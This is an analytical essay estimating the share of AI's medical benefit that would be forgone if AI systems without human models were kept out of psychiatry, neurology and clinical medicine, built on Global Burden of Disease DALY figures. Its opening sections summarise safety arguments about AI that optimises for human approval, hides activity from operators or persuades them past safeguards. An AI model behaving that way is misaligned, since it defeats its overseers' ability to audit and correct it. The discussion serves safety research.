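# How Much Health Benefit Would Be Lost if AI Were Kept Out of Psychiatry, Neurology and Clinical Medicine

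## The proposed restriction and the quantity to be estimated

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. One proposal in the field is to build powerful AI systems that learn as little as possible about people, including how they think, what they want and what persuades them. Such a system could still work on mathematics, materials or the chemistry of proteins. It could not work on depression or schizophrenia, because studying them means studying human minds. The restriction would probably also exclude much of neurology and much of clinical medicine, which here means work with patients (trials, diagnosis, treatment decisions and delivery of care) for any disease.

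The proposal would therefore sacrifice some health benefit, and estimating how much requires a few definitions. A *human model* is whatever an AI system has learned that lets it predict or represent human preferences, thought or behaviour. The *restriction* bars anyone from training an AI system on, or using it in, fields that teach it about human minds. The *excluded diseases* are those the restriction prevents AI from studying, and a stricter reading of the rule excludes more of them. The *forgone share*, which is the quantity to estimate, is the health benefit lost to the restriction divided by the total health benefit that unrestricted AI would bring.

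### Why some researchers want AI without human models

*Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, is the standard statement of the case. It starts from the difference between what people want after reflection and what they approve of when they have limited time and information to judge a result. An AI system that learns from human approval learns what people approve of. If it becomes very good at winning approval, its results may diverge from the good outcomes that approval was supposed to indicate. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once someone optimises for it.

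Their main example is a transit system for a new city. Engineers run an AI system on invented city data, and it returns a sensible-looking design with metrics and arguments in its favour. The engineers must then decide whether to build it. If the system has no human model, a design that looks good probably is good, because the system had no way to aim for looking good. If it has a detailed model of what people find convincing, looking good is weaker evidence, because the reviewers' judgement was meant to be an independent audit and the system has already learned from it. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares by working through past tests. The student's score rises but becomes a worse measure of how well they know the subject.

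Leaving out human models reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Engineers who reject odd-looking designs and adjust the system until they like its output are also selecting for designs that please them. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is much weaker than the pressure inside training because it acts far less often, once per round of debugging.

Manipulation is the other central worry. A system that hides an activity from its operators has to predict what they will overlook, and one that persuades them to let it past a safeguard has to predict how they will respond. A good psychological model of people makes both tasks much easier. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that only a small design change separates a system that models people accurately from one that uses the model against them.

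That closeness matters because software has bugs. If a bug reversed the sign of the objective, the system would work against its goal. A system meant to solve abstract puzzles would then be useless, but one whose goal accurately represented what people value could produce an outcome about as bad as any possible. An accurate record of human values also gives outsiders something to threaten if they want leverage over a system that protects those values. Kumar and Garrabrant add two more speculative concerns, that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and that it might contain something that pursues goals of its own, though they expect the second to add only a little risk.

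The two authors ask for more research on systems without human models, alongside the usual kind, but do not call for a ban. They say that their arguments are not decisive. The restriction is stricter than what they propose, and considering its consequences for medicine extends their argument.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a design along these lines called STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems from those subjects. They would also inspect the neural network's internal workings with transparency tools to check that the model is not reasoning about anything outside its sandbox. The aim is a strong problem solver with little ability to deceive people.

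Hubinger is not sure the design would be safe. He thinks the best possible STEM AI would still acquire goals at odds with human ones, so the plan depends on the training and the inspection to prevent that in practice. A model that reasons only about its sandbox could also build another model that reasons about things outside the sandbox. And because STEM AI cannot reason about people, it cannot help make later AI systems safe for them. It might speed up technology, including the technology for building dangerous AI, without helping to make AI safer.

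### The objection that it would be less useful

Hubinger also judges each design on what he calls performance competitiveness, meaning whether the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. He considers narrowness one of STEM AI's biggest problems on this criterion, since confinement to technical subjects could "massively limit the applicability" of the system. But he also notes that problems like protein folding are purely technical, and that solving them could bring enormous economic gains and meet major social needs, such as curing major illnesses.

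The disagreement about medicine concerns that example. Whether STEM AI could cure major illnesses depends on which illnesses one means and which steps of a cure the system may carry out. Knowledge of protein structure helps in designing drugs for both cancer and Alzheimer's disease, but a strict version of the restriction would rule out the Alzheimer's project. Hubinger himself suggests that developers might use a STEM AI for whole-brain emulation, the detailed copying of a brain into software, because that could help with safety research. It is hard to think of a project that would teach an AI system more about human minds. So even a sympathetic account of the idea does not settle which projects the restriction would allow.

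Kumar and Garrabrant raise the usefulness objection to their own proposal. Without a human model, a system has no direct information about what would be useful, so somebody else must translate each useful goal into a precise task that makes no reference to people. Some medical goals can be stated this way, such as finding a molecule that binds to a particular receptor, but there is no obvious way to translate "make this patient's life more bearable." Even the receptor task carries some information about people, since somebody chose that receptor for a reason, and Kumar and Garrabrant concede that this is true to a small degree of nearly every task. They also allow that modelling people may be the best way to achieve high performance on many tasks.

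The restriction also reduces oversight, which is itself a safety measure. When people check a system's reasoning as well as its final answers, their corrections contain information about how people think, so a developer who takes the restriction seriously has to give up some of that supervision.

These objections all point in the same direction, but none includes an estimate of how much benefit would be lost, which matters most for a decision. A rule that gives up 5% of AI's medical benefit is a different proposal from one that gives up 60%, even if both reduce the risk by the same amount. Hubinger makes the general point when he dismisses the option of doing nothing, which carries no risk of its own but leaves the world no better off. A large loss also gives developers and governments a lasting reason to abandon the rule or never adopt it, and a restriction protects very little if only the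 most cautious developer follows it.

### Whether anyone has built one

As of October 2026, no developer is known to have trained a general-purpose system under the restriction. The leading systems are language models, which learn from text that people wrote, much of it about people, and are then refined with human feedback. They acquire human models at both stages. Some narrow systems work without human models, such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which learned from protein data.

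The closest practical experiment concerned bioweapons. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), *Deep Ignorance* trained versions of an open-source language model on data from which material related to bioweapons had been removed, using safe stand-ins for the truly dangerous content. The filtered models were worse at producing harmful information and did about as well as before on most other tasks. This makes it more credible that developers can keep a subject out of a model by filtering its training data, with little loss of ability elsewhere. It gives much less reason to think they could do the same for human minds, because bioweapons take up a small share of written text, whereas almost any novel, court judgment or hospital record contains information about how people think.

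Other safety researchers propose limiting an AI system's agency instead of what it may learn. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from the nonprofit AI safety organisation LawZero, describes a system built around a predictor that models the world as accurately and neutrally as it can and is not trained to act in the world or hold a conversation. That aim does not exclude people from the world being modelled, so a design of this type could in principle study schizophrenia. The forgone share results from restricting what an AI system may learn, so it does not apply to every cautious design.

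### Units: the DALY and its parts

Adding up benefits across diseases as different as malaria and anxiety requires a common unit. The usual choice is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. The main source of DALY figures is the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), which estimates them for every disease, country and year. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (GBD 2023 Disease and Injury and Risk Factor Collaborators, 2025) describes how the study calculates DALYs from two parts, one for death and one for illness.

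**Years of life lost (YLLs)** measure early death. For each death, GBD counts the years that a person of that age could still have expected to live, using the same standard life expectancy for everyone. For example, *Updated trends in the global prevalence and burden of mental disorders, 1990–2023* (GBD 2023 Mental Disorder Collaborators, 2026) attributes 237 deaths and 13,300 YLLs to anorexia nervosa in 2023, an average of about 56 YLLs per death.

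**Disability weights** measure how bad it is to live with a condition, on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (equivalent to death). GBD derives them from surveys of the general public in nine countries, including Bangladesh and the United States, and from an open internet survey. Respondents read two descriptions of people in poor health, each of 35 words or fewer, and say which person is healthier. They also compare programmes that save lives with programmes that prevent illness, and GBD uses these comparisons to place the answers on the 0-to-1 scale. One disease can have several weights. According to *Burden of Depressive Disorders by Country, Sex, Age, and Year*, the 2010 round of GBD set separate weights for mild, moderate and severe major depression. If the weight for moderate depression were 0.4, two and a half years in that state would count as much as one year lost to death.

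**Years lived with disability (YLDs)** are the number of people in a state of health multiplied by that state's weight. At a weight of 0.4, a thousand people who each spend a year with moderate depression add 400 YLDs.

The 0.4 is a round number chosen for easy arithmetic, and real weights vary widely with the survey and the definition. *Estimation of Years Lived with Disability Using a Prevalence-Based Approach*, a Korean study, used a national weight of 0.756 for a moderate depressive episode and 0.551 for a mild one. The Mental Disorder Collaborators' global figures, 47.5 million DALYs over 236 million cases of major depression, work out to only about 0.20 per case. That global figure averages over all levels of severity and is corrected for other illnesses, but the Korean weight for *mild* depression is still more than twice as high, and a difference in severity can hardly account for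 that. The choice of weights matters more in psychiatry than anywhere else in medicine, because GBD records almost no deaths from mental disorders and their burden is almost entirely YLDs.

A **DALY** total is the sum of YLLs and YLDs. The GBD estimate for anorexia in 2023 is 847,000 DALYs, made up of 13,300 YLLs and roughly 834,000 YLDs. A hypothetical patient who lives for ten years with an illness of weight 0.3 and then dies 20 years early accounts for 3 + 20 = 23 DALYs.

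Before DALYs from different diseases can be added together, they need an adjustment for people who have several conditions at once, because adding the disability weights would overstate the health these people lose. GBD instead multiplies the fractions of health that each condition leaves. Someone with two conditions weighted 0.4 and 0.2 keeps 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of full health, so the loss is 0.52 rather than 0.6, and GBD divides the 0.08 difference between the two conditions. This method assumes that illnesses occur independently of one another. Depression often accompanies other illness, so the assumption is rough for psychiatry.

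### The formula

Three numbers for each disease are enough to calculate the forgone share. The first is its *burden*, in DALYs. The *avertable fraction* is the part of that burden that unrestricted AI would remove within a stated period, such as twenty years. The *loss fraction* is the part of this avertable burden that would not be removed under the restriction. Then:

forgone share = Σ (burden × avertable fraction × loss fraction) ÷ Σ (burden × avertable fraction)

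Both sums include all diseases, whether or not the restriction applies to them. The denominator is the total health benefit that unrestricted AI would produce, and the numerator is the part of that benefit the restriction would eliminate.

It is tempting to skip most of this and use the *burden share*, which is the excluded diseases' DALYs divided by all DALYs. GBD publishes what one needs for that, and a first answer takes minutes: mental disorders alone made up 6.1% of the global total in 2023. The burden share equals the forgone share under three assumptions:

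1. The avertable fraction is the same for every disease.
2. In the excluded diseases, the restriction destroys the whole benefit (a loss fraction of 1).
3. In all other diseases, it destroys none of it (a loss fraction of 0).

Let *a* be the common avertable fraction. Under the second and third assumptions, the numerator reduces to *a* times the DALYs of the excluded diseases, and the denominator is *a* times all DALYs. The *a* cancels, leaving the burden share. If any of the assumptions fails, the two figures can agree only if errors happen to offset each other.

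A hypothetical world with 1,000 DALYs of disease shows how much each assumption matters. Excluded diseases account for 100 of those DALYs, so the burden share is 10%. Unless the table states otherwise, unrestricted AI in this world would avert half of each disease's burden.

| What changes | Whole benefit of AI (DALYs) | Benefit lost (DALYs) | Forgone share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: all three assumptions hold | 500 | 50 | 10% |
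| AI averts only a quarter of the burden of excluded diseases | 475 | 25 | 5% |
| Patients with excluded diseases lose 60% of the benefit, not all of it | 500 | 30 | 6% |
| Patients with other diseases lose 20% of the benefit | 500 | 140 | 28% |
| All three changes together | 475 | 105 | 22% |

The first two changes lower the estimate, though the first could just as easily raise it if AI turned out to be better at treating brain disease than heart disease. The third change has a much larger effect. Other diseases account for nine-tenths of the burden in this world, so losing one-ninth of the benefit there is as large a loss as losing all of it in the excluded diseases. Such a loss is likely if the restriction covers clinical medicine, because new heart drugs have to be tested on patients. An estimate that counts only psychiatry and neurology's share of the burden may therefore miss the largest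 part of the loss.

If every avertable fraction doubles, the formula's numerator and denominator both double, so the forgone share stays the same. The sweeping medical promises of AI company leaders therefore affect how many DALYs are at stake but not the share, unless AI does better with some diseases than with others. Estimating the share requires knowing how AI's benefits compare across fields, but not how much AI will achieve in total. If that total is large, even a small forgone share can be a great many years of healthy life.

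### The lack of a published estimate

There appears to be no published estimate of the share of the health benefit that would be lost. Kumar and Garrabrant name the loss of usefulness as a difficulty but do not measure it. Hubinger weighs narrowness against the promise of cures but does not quantify either.

Epidemiologists make calculations of the same form for other purposes. To find how much disease is due to smoking, for example, GBD estimates a population attributable fraction, the proportion of a disease's burden that would not have occurred if exposure had been at the lowest-risk level. It then multiplies the burden by that fraction. Using this method, the Disease and Injury and Risk Factor Collaborators attribute 1.27 billion of the world's 2.80 billion DALYs in 2023 to 88 risk factors. An avertable fraction similarly compares the world as it is with a world that differs in one respect,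 and the burden is multiplied by it in the same way.

The evidence here is much weaker than GBD's, though. GBD's relative risks come from more than 3,800 sources, including randomised trials and studies that followed people for years, and researchers can observe how many people smoke. Nobody has observed a world in which advanced AI has worked on disease for twenty years, with or without the restriction. So although the burden term in the formula is based on measurement, the avertable and loss fractions have to be estimated by judgement, constrained by partial evidence.

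## Deciding which diseases and activities the restriction excludes

Psychiatry and neurology each cover a group of diseases, while clinical medicine is a kind of work that doctors do for every disease. Keeping AI out of psychiatry would exclude it from all work on schizophrenia, from genetics to patient care. If AI were kept out of clinical medicine instead, no disease would be excluded entirely. AI could still look for a molecule that strengthens a failing heart, but it could not choose patients for the drug's trial, read their records or help a doctor set the dose.

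In the formula, excluding a disease therefore raises that disease's own loss fraction, while a ban on clinical work raises the loss fraction of every other disease, so the excluded diseases have to be listed first. Treating clinical medicine as one more group of diseases would mean subtracting the trials of schizophrenia drugs twice, once under psychiatry and once under clinical medicine. There would also be no DALY figure to use, because GBD divides burden by disease and has no entry for clinical work.

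### How GBD sorts conditions

The list has to use GBD's categories, which form a four-level hierarchy. In the 2021 round, according to *The burden of diseases, injuries, and risk factors by state*, the hierarchy had three broad groups at the top, then 22 clusters, then 175 causes, some of which split further at the fourth level. Migraine, for example, is a headache disorder, which is a neurological disorder, which is a noncommunicable disease. The causes at each level do not overlap, and together they cover all ill health.

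*Updated trends in the global prevalence and burden of mental disorders, 1990–2023* lists 12 conditions in the mental disorders cluster: anxiety disorders, major depression, dysthymia (a milder, long-lasting depression), bipolar disorder, schizophrenia, autism, conduct disorder, attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), anorexia, bulimia, intellectual disability of unknown cause, and a residual category of personality disorders. The neurological cluster contains Alzheimer's disease and other dementias, Parkinson's disease, epilepsy of unknown cause, multiple sclerosis, motor neuron disease, headaches, and a residual category that includes Huntington's disease and muscular dystrophy.

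Many conditions that affect the brain are in neither cluster. Stovner, Knudsen and colleagues (2026), in *The burden of brain disorders in Norway*, had to assemble their own list because GBD has no overall category for brain disorders. They found stroke under cardiovascular diseases, meningitis and encephalitis under infections, brain cancer under cancers, and both suicide and damage to the brain and spinal cord under injuries. Arias, Saxena and Verguet (2022), in *Quantifying the global burden of mental disorders and their economic value*, note that GBD grouped alcohol and drug use disorders with mental disorders until its 2017 round, which moved them to a separate cluster.

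Part of the explanation is that GBD attributes each death to a single underlying cause, which *Global, regional, and national age-sex specific mortality for 264 causes of death* defines as the cause that started the series of events leading to the death. GBD groups stroke with heart disease because a stroke starts in a blood vessel. It counts a suicide as self-harm even when depression led to it. Anorexia is the only mental disorder that GBD accepts as an underlying cause of death. If a man with schizophrenia dies of a heart attack at 50, the schizophrenia total includes only the years he lived with the disorder.

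### Longer lists of nervous-system conditions

Neurologists have long thought the neurological cluster too small. Valery Feigin and colleagues, using the 2015 and 2016 rounds of GBD, added stroke, meningitis, encephalitis, tetanus, brain and spinal cord injury, and brain cancer, bringing the total to 15 conditions. *Global, regional, and national burden of disorders affecting the nervous system, 1990–2021* (GBD 2021 Nervous System Disorders Collaborators, 2024) raised the total to 37.

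The 22 additions include autism, ADHD and intellectual disability of unknown cause, all taken from the mental disorders category. They also include neonatal encephalopathy (brain damage in newborns, often from lack of oxygen at birth), neural tube defects, rabies and fetal alcohol syndrome. Others are effects of more general conditions on the nervous system, such as nerve damage from diabetes, cerebral malaria, and cognitive impairment after COVID-19 or premature birth.

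For these general illnesses, the Collaborators counted only the neurological outcomes among those GBD records for each disease. For COVID-19, they included lasting cognitive symptoms but not fatigue or breathing problems. For people with Down syndrome who have both an intellectual disability and a heart defect, they used the disability weight for the intellectual disability alone. They could not separate out the neurological effects of HIV, so the result is incomplete. The 37 conditions also exclude depression, anxiety, schizophrenia and addiction, so they don't cover everything people ordinarily call a brain disorder.

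*The burden of noncommunicable and injury-related nervous system disorders in the Americas* (Martinez, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter list of 19 conditions, which follows the World Health Organization's action plan on neurological disorders and leaves out infections. It lists three types of stroke and two groups of nervous-system cancer separately, so its 19 conditions become 16 when counted the other study's way. All 16 are among that study's 37. The 21 missing conditions are mostly infections, damage around birth and complications of other illnesses, including meningitis, neonatal encephalopathy and diabetic neuropathy. The shorter list still includes autism, ADHD and intellectual disability.

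None of these researchers was asking which diseases teach an AI system about minds. Stovner and colleagues acknowledge that the category "brain disorders" began partly as advocacy, because doctors' and patients' organisations felt these conditions received too little money and attention. Including every condition that harms a nerve makes sense when arguing for more neurology funding, but not when applying the restriction.

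### Where ICD-11 differs

The other widely used classification is the *International Classification of Diseases*, which the World Health Organization maintains and hospitals use for their records. Its eleventh revision, ICD-11, took effect in January 2022 and draws some boundaries differently from GBD.

ICD-11 now classifies stroke as a disease of the nervous system. The European Federation of Neurological Associations gives two reasons for this in *ICD 11 comes into force, with stroke reclassified*: patients die or become disabled because the brain stops working properly, and earlier editions already listed a loss of blood supply to the gut or the eye under the organ affected. Addiction is in the mental disorders chapter, as Volpe (2017) reported in *The development of the ICD-11 chapter on mental disorders* before ICD-11 was published. Sleep disorders have their own chapter.

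Psychiatry and neurology argued for several years over where ICD-11 should classify dementia, according to *Neurocognitive disorders in ICD‐11* (Gaebel, Reed and Jakob, 2019). A 2016 draft moved the dementias to the nervous system chapter. Psychiatric and psychological associations protested, and in 2017 the World Health Organization moved them back to the mental disorders chapter. Under the settlement, that chapter covers dementia as a set of symptoms, while the nervous system chapter covers Alzheimer's disease as a cause of it. Neurologists still object, and Claudio Bassetti, writing as president of the European Academy of Neurology, hoped that a later edition would reunite the two under neurology.

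A developer who bars an AI system from "mental disorders" also bars it from dementia and addiction if the rule uses the ICD-11 definition, but from neither if it uses the GBD definition.

### Two rules for exclusion

There are two obvious ways to decide which diseases to exclude. The *specialty rule* excludes a disease if psychiatrists or neurologists normally treat it. The *knowledge rule* excludes it if research on its causes and treatment requires an AI system to learn how people think, feel or behave. As a rough test, if most of the laboratory research could continue without any record of what patients say, want and do, the knowledge rule does not exclude the disease.

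The knowledge rule is limited to laboratory work because researchers ask patients how they feel in trials of almost any treatment, so a rule that covered trials would exclude almost all of medicine. The ban on clinical work already covers trials.

Both rules exclude AI from work on some conditions. Psychiatrists treat addiction, and much of the research on it is about craving, choice and relapse. Autism is on both of the nervous-system lists, but clinicians diagnose it from social behaviour, and an AI system that studied it seriously would learn a lot about how people understand one another. Intellectual disability of unknown cause fits the exclusion less well than the rest of the mental disorders cluster. Martinez and colleagues attribute nearly 60% of its burden in the Americas to lead exposure, and removing lead requires no knowledge of minds. The condition is a small part of the cluster,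 though, and probably doesn't need a separate line.

The whole burden of self-harm belongs on the list, because predicting whether a desperate person will attempt suicide requires a model of that person, whether or not they have a diagnosis. *The Burden Attributable to Mental and Substance Use Disorders as Risk Factors* attributes 22.5 million of the 36.2 million DALYs from suicide in 2010, or about 62%, to mental and substance use disorders. Daniel Vigo and colleagues had counted all suicide as mental disorder, which Arias and colleagues, who build on their work, think is too much. That disagreement is about what causes suicide, but the restriction depends on what an AI system would have to learn to prevent it.

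The rules also give roughly the same result for neonatal encephalopathy, meningitis, brain cancer and diabetic neuropathy: all four should stay open. Neurologists see some of these patients, but obstetricians, infection specialists, cancer doctors and diabetes doctors do much of the work. In the Nervous System Disorders Collaborators' figures, early death accounts for more than 90% of the burden of each of the first three, and research on preventing those deaths deals with oxygen supply, bacteria and tumour cells. Diabetic neuropathy causes pain and numbness rather than death, but it begins with diabetes. Together the four make up about a quarter of the burden of the study's 37 conditions, so using its total as the figure for "neurology" includes a large amount of disease that neither rule would exclude.

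The remaining hard cases divide the rules.

**Stroke** matters most because it is the largest of the 37 conditions, with more than a third of their combined burden. The specialty rule excludes it because neurologists treat it, but the knowledge rule mostly allows it. High blood pressure is the leading risk factor, early death accounts for about nine-tenths of the burden, and an AI system can study clots and artery walls without learning anything about the patient. Helping someone recover their speech after a stroke does require knowing about the person, but that is largely clinical work. EFNA's argument for moving stroke is reasonable as to where the damage occurs, but it doesn't affect what a researcher needs to know.

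**Alzheimer's disease** splits along the same line as in ICD-11, so the knowledge rule gives a clear answer for each research project but not for the disease as a whole. Jessen and Broich (2025), in *Dementia*, describe a shift from diagnosing dementia by its symptoms to diagnosing the underlying disease by biological markers. Brain scans and spinal fluid tests can now detect a build-up of the proteins amyloid and tau, sometimes before a patient meets the criteria for dementia, and the first drugs directed at amyloid require such a test. Work on those proteins is chemistry, which the knowledge rule would allow. But patients and families want treatment for memory loss, apathy, agitation and delusions, and Jessen and Broich note that the mental and behavioural symptoms take up a large part of medical and nursing care. A researcher who wants to know why the same amount of amyloid disables one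 person more than another has to study thinking.

**Epilepsy** looks easier, since a seizure is an electrical event and much of the research could use cells and animals, but a cautious developer would still close off part of the research. Doctors record electrical activity from the brains of patients who are awake, talking and making decisions, sometimes through electrodes inside the skull. An AI system trained on enough of these recordings might learn about much more than seizures, so the developer would keep them out even if the aim was only to study epilepsy.

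The specialty rule works worst for **migraine and other chronic pain**. In *Chronic Pain in the ICD-11*, Barke, Korwisi and Rief (2022) criticize the previous edition of the ICD for scattering pain diagnoses across chapters by the specialty that tended to treat them. Migraine was classed as a nervous system disease and low back pain as a musculoskeletal one. A restriction that follows specialties repeats the mistake by keeping AI out of migraine but not back pain, though both depend on what the patient reports. ICD-11 now groups chronic pain together and defines it as the product of biological, psychological and social factors. Chronic migraine and chronic low back pain can both be classed as "chronic primary pain", a diagnosis that requires significant emotional distress or disability. Under that definition, a strict knowledge rule would exclude at least part of both.

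The share of musculoskeletal burden that should count as mental disorder is close to guesswork. Vigo and colleagues moved a third of it to mental disorders to represent pain without a matching bodily cause. Arias and colleagues kept one third as their main assumption and also tried one sixth and one half, a wide range for a category this common.

The knowledge rule is closer to the purpose of the restriction, but the specialty rule is easier to enforce. Hospitals and journals already organize their work by specialty, and an inspector can check whether a dataset came from a neurology ward. Under the knowledge rule, someone has to judge every project, and the developer has an interest in the answer. A real restriction would probably start from specialties and then make exceptions, so an estimate should cover more than one list of excluded diseases and activities.

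### The three lists

The narrow list contains the conditions that both rules exclude. It groups mental disorders with substance use and self-harm because it would be odd to forbid research on depression but allow it on suicide. *The burden of mental disorders, substance use disorders and self-harm* uses the same grouping for young people in Europe. The middle list, which adds GBD's neurological cluster, is the plainest reading of "psychiatry and neurology". The wide list is for a developer who does not trust anyone to separate the biology of the nervous system from the mind, and so it also excludes all 37 nervous-system conditions and a share of chronic pain.

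| Conditions | Where GBD counts them | Narrow | Middle | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 12 mental disorders, including autism and ADHD | Mental disorders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alcohol and drug use disorders | Substance use disorders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suicide and other self-harm | Injuries | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alzheimer's disease and other dementias, Parkinson's disease, epilepsy, multiple sclerosis, motor neuron disease, migraine, tension-type headache, other neurological disorders | Neurological disorders | No | Yes | Yes |
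| Stroke | Cardiovascular diseases | No | No | Yes |
| Brain and other nervous-system cancers | Cancers | No | No | Yes |
| Meningitis, encephalitis, tetanus, rabies | Infectious diseases | No | No | Yes |
| Brain and spinal cord injury | Injuries | No | No | Yes |
| Neonatal encephalopathy, neural tube defects | Neonatal and congenital conditions | No | No | Yes |
| Diabetic neuropathy and the rest of the 37 conditions | Mostly under the disease that causes them | No | No | Yes |
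| One third of musculoskeletal disorders, for chronic pain | Musculoskeletal disorders | No | No | Yes |

The main difference between the middle list and the specialty rule is that the middle list leaves out stroke. Stroke is big enough to change the result, so an estimate that uses the middle list should also report the figure with stroke added. A listed disease can still have a loss fraction below 1, for example if a lenient version of the restriction allowed protein research on Alzheimer's.

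To avoid double counting, any condition added to the excluded list must come out of its GBD category, so that the excluded diseases and all other diseases still add up to GBD's total for the year. Under the wide list, stroke moves out of cardiovascular disease and diabetic neuropathy moves out of diabetes, but the rest of diabetes stays where it was.

The most likely mistake is to add the total for the 37 conditions to the total for mental disorders, which would count autism, ADHD and intellectual disability twice. Together, these three came to about 16 million DALYs in 2021. Brain damage from a suicide attempt could also be counted twice, under self-harm and under brain injury, and should stay under self-harm. The Nervous System Disorders Collaborators made similar choices within their own list, and counted epilepsy that results from premature birth under premature birth only.

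For this calculation, early deaths among people with mental disorders should stay under the causes where GBD already counts them, such as heart disease and cancer. Arias and colleagues draw on a review of 148 studies in which people with mental disorders died at 2.2 times the rate of others, mostly from ordinary illnesses, and they reassign some of the lost years of life to mental disorders. That is a fair way to show how much harm mental illness does, but here it would exclude years that an AI system might still help to save.

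The sums have to use DALYs rather than numbers of patients, because one person can have several conditions. Some 3.4 billion people had at least one of the 37 conditions in 2021, and there were 1.17 billion cases of mental disorder in 2023, but adding the two figures would mix different years and count everyone with both migraine and anxiety twice. *Global, regional, and national incidence, prevalence, and years lived with disability* explains that GBD divides disability among health outcomes that do not overlap, so its YLDs add up from one level of the hierarchy to the next. GBD revises its past estimates with each round, so every DALY figure in a calculation should come from the same round. For the wide list that means 2021, because the Collaborators' separate figures for conditions like diabetic neuropathy come from that round.

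## The excluded diseases' share of the global burden of disease

Mental disorders, which are on all three lists, accounted for 171 million of the world's 2.80 billion DALYs in 2023, or 6.1%, according to *Updated trends in the global prevalence and burden of mental disorders, 1990–2023*. They were the fifth largest of GBD's 22 clusters of causes.

GBD gives each figure a 95% uncertainty interval, a range meant to contain the true value 19 times out of 20. For mental disorders, the range is 127 to 228 million DALYs, or 4.8% to 7.6% of the world total. Dividing 127 and 228 million by that total, 2.80 billion, would give a wider range, 4.5% to 8.1%. The published range is narrower because some errors affect both the mental disorder figure and the world total. For example, if the disability weight for depression is too high, both figures will be too high. Shares calculated from published totals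 therefore tend to overstate the uncertainty a little.

Anxiety disorders (55.4 million DALYs) and major depression (47.5 million) make up 60% of the cluster's DALYs, compared with 17.0 million for schizophrenia and 7.6 million for bipolar disorder. GBD's figures for anxiety and depression come mostly from surveys, which need a threshold to separate a disorder from ordinary distress. Juan Ramón Barrada, a psychologist who commented on the study in Science Media Centre Spain's *Nearly 1.2 billion people worldwide suffer from mental health disorders*, compares this to counting the world's tall people, where the total depends on the height chosen as the cutoff.

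The division into mild, moderate and severe cases is even weaker. GBD bases it on a few surveys, mostly from rich countries, including one from Australia in 1997, and applies the same division to every country and year. The uncertainty interval probably doesn't capture all the error this could cause.

### The narrow and middle lists

This table builds up the narrow and middle lists from their components. Two of the figures are approximate.

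| Component | DALYs in 2023 (millions) | Share of all DALYs |
|---|---|---|
| Mental disorders | 171 | 6.1% |
| Self-harm | 35 | 1.3% |
| Alcohol and drug use disorders | about 35 | 1.3% |
| **Narrow list** | **241** | **8.6%** |
| Neurological disorders | about 115 | 4.1% |
| **Middle list** | **356** | **12.7%** |
| Stroke | 157 | 5.6% |
| **Middle list with stroke** | **513** | **18.3%** |

The figures for self-harm and stroke come from *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*, which also puts the disability from alcohol use disorders at 11.6 million YLDs. The total of 35 million is a round estimate that adds deaths from alcohol and the whole burden of drug use disorders. If it is wrong by 10 million, each list's share of the global burden changes by less than half a percentage point.

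*The burden of neurological diseases in G7 countries from 1990 to 2021* reports that neurological disorders caused 112.0 million DALYs worldwide in 2021. Headaches and dementia make up most of this burden, and their DALYs grew by 18% and 58% respectively between 2010 and 2023. At that pace, two more years add about 4 million DALYs, giving a rounded 2023 estimate of 115 million. Exact 2023 totals for either group are available in GBD's public results tool.

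*Brain disorders account for >15 percent of global health loss* (Manzano, 2023), an independent report of GBD results, provides a rough check on the table. It covers a conference presentation that combined mental illness, neurological conditions and stroke, using data that Manzano dates to 2021. The same three groups in the table add up to 443 million DALYs, or 15.8%, which agrees with the title's figure of more than 15%.

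The uncertainty in the middle list comes mainly from mental disorders and dementia. GBD estimates the burden of dementia at 39.8 million DALYs, with an interval from 18 to 81 million, and the top of that range would by itself raise the list's share by about 1.5 percentage points. Treating the errors as independent and taking the square root of the sum of their squares, with an allowance of 10 million DALYs either way for substance use, gives roughly 7% to 11% for the narrow list and 11% to 15% for the middle list. The true ranges are probably somewhat wider, because the disability weights all come from the same surveys and the errors are therefore not independent.

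### The wide list

The figures for the wide list have to come from GBD's 2021 round. *Global, regional, and national burden of disorders affecting the nervous system, 1990–2021* estimates the burden of the 37 conditions at 443 million DALYs, with an interval of 378 to 521 million. (The 2023 sum for mental disorders, neurological disorders and stroke matches this figure by coincidence.) The 37 conditions made up 15.4% of that round's total for all causes, which was 2.88 billion DALYs.

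Medical Xpress (2024) reported that neurodevelopmental conditions and neurological conditions in children caused 80 million DALYs in 2021. That is less than 3% of the world total. The article's figure of 18% of all DALYs is actually a share of the 443 million DALYs. Using 18% in the formula would exaggerate that group's burden more than sixfold.

The rest of the wide list takes three additions:

1. **Mental disorders that are not among the 37 conditions.** The 2021 round put the whole cluster at about 155 million DALYs. Taking out 16 million for autism, ADHD and intellectual disability leaves 139 million.
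2. **Substance use and self-harm.** Together these come to about 70 million, assuming that 2021 was close to 2023.
3. **One third of musculoskeletal disorders.** Low back pain, neck pain, osteoarthritis and the residual musculoskeletal category came to about 159 million DALYs in 2023. The total for 2021 was probably slightly lower, so a third of it is about 50 million.

The sum is 702 million DALYs, or 24.4% of the world total. The neurological cluster has no separate line because all its main diseases are already among the 37 conditions. Moving a sixth of the musculoskeletal burden instead of a third would lower the share to 23.5%, and moving half would raise it to 25.2%. Combining the errors as before gives a range of about 22% to 28%.

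Failing to remove the overlap would add only 0.6 percentage points to the world figure, but it would inflate an estimate for young people more. In *US Burden of Disorders Affecting the Nervous System*, which uses the same set of conditions, autism and ADHD account for about a fifth of the nervous-system burden among Americans aged 5 to 19. Among people over 80, they account for very little of it, while dementia accounts for nearly half.

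### Deaths that GBD counts under other causes

Mental disorders caused 17.3% of the world's YLDs in 2023, more than any other cluster, but almost none of its YLLs. Because YLLs made up 65% of all DALYs that year, a group of diseases with no recorded deaths would have accounted for only 35% of DALYs even if it had caused all YLDs.

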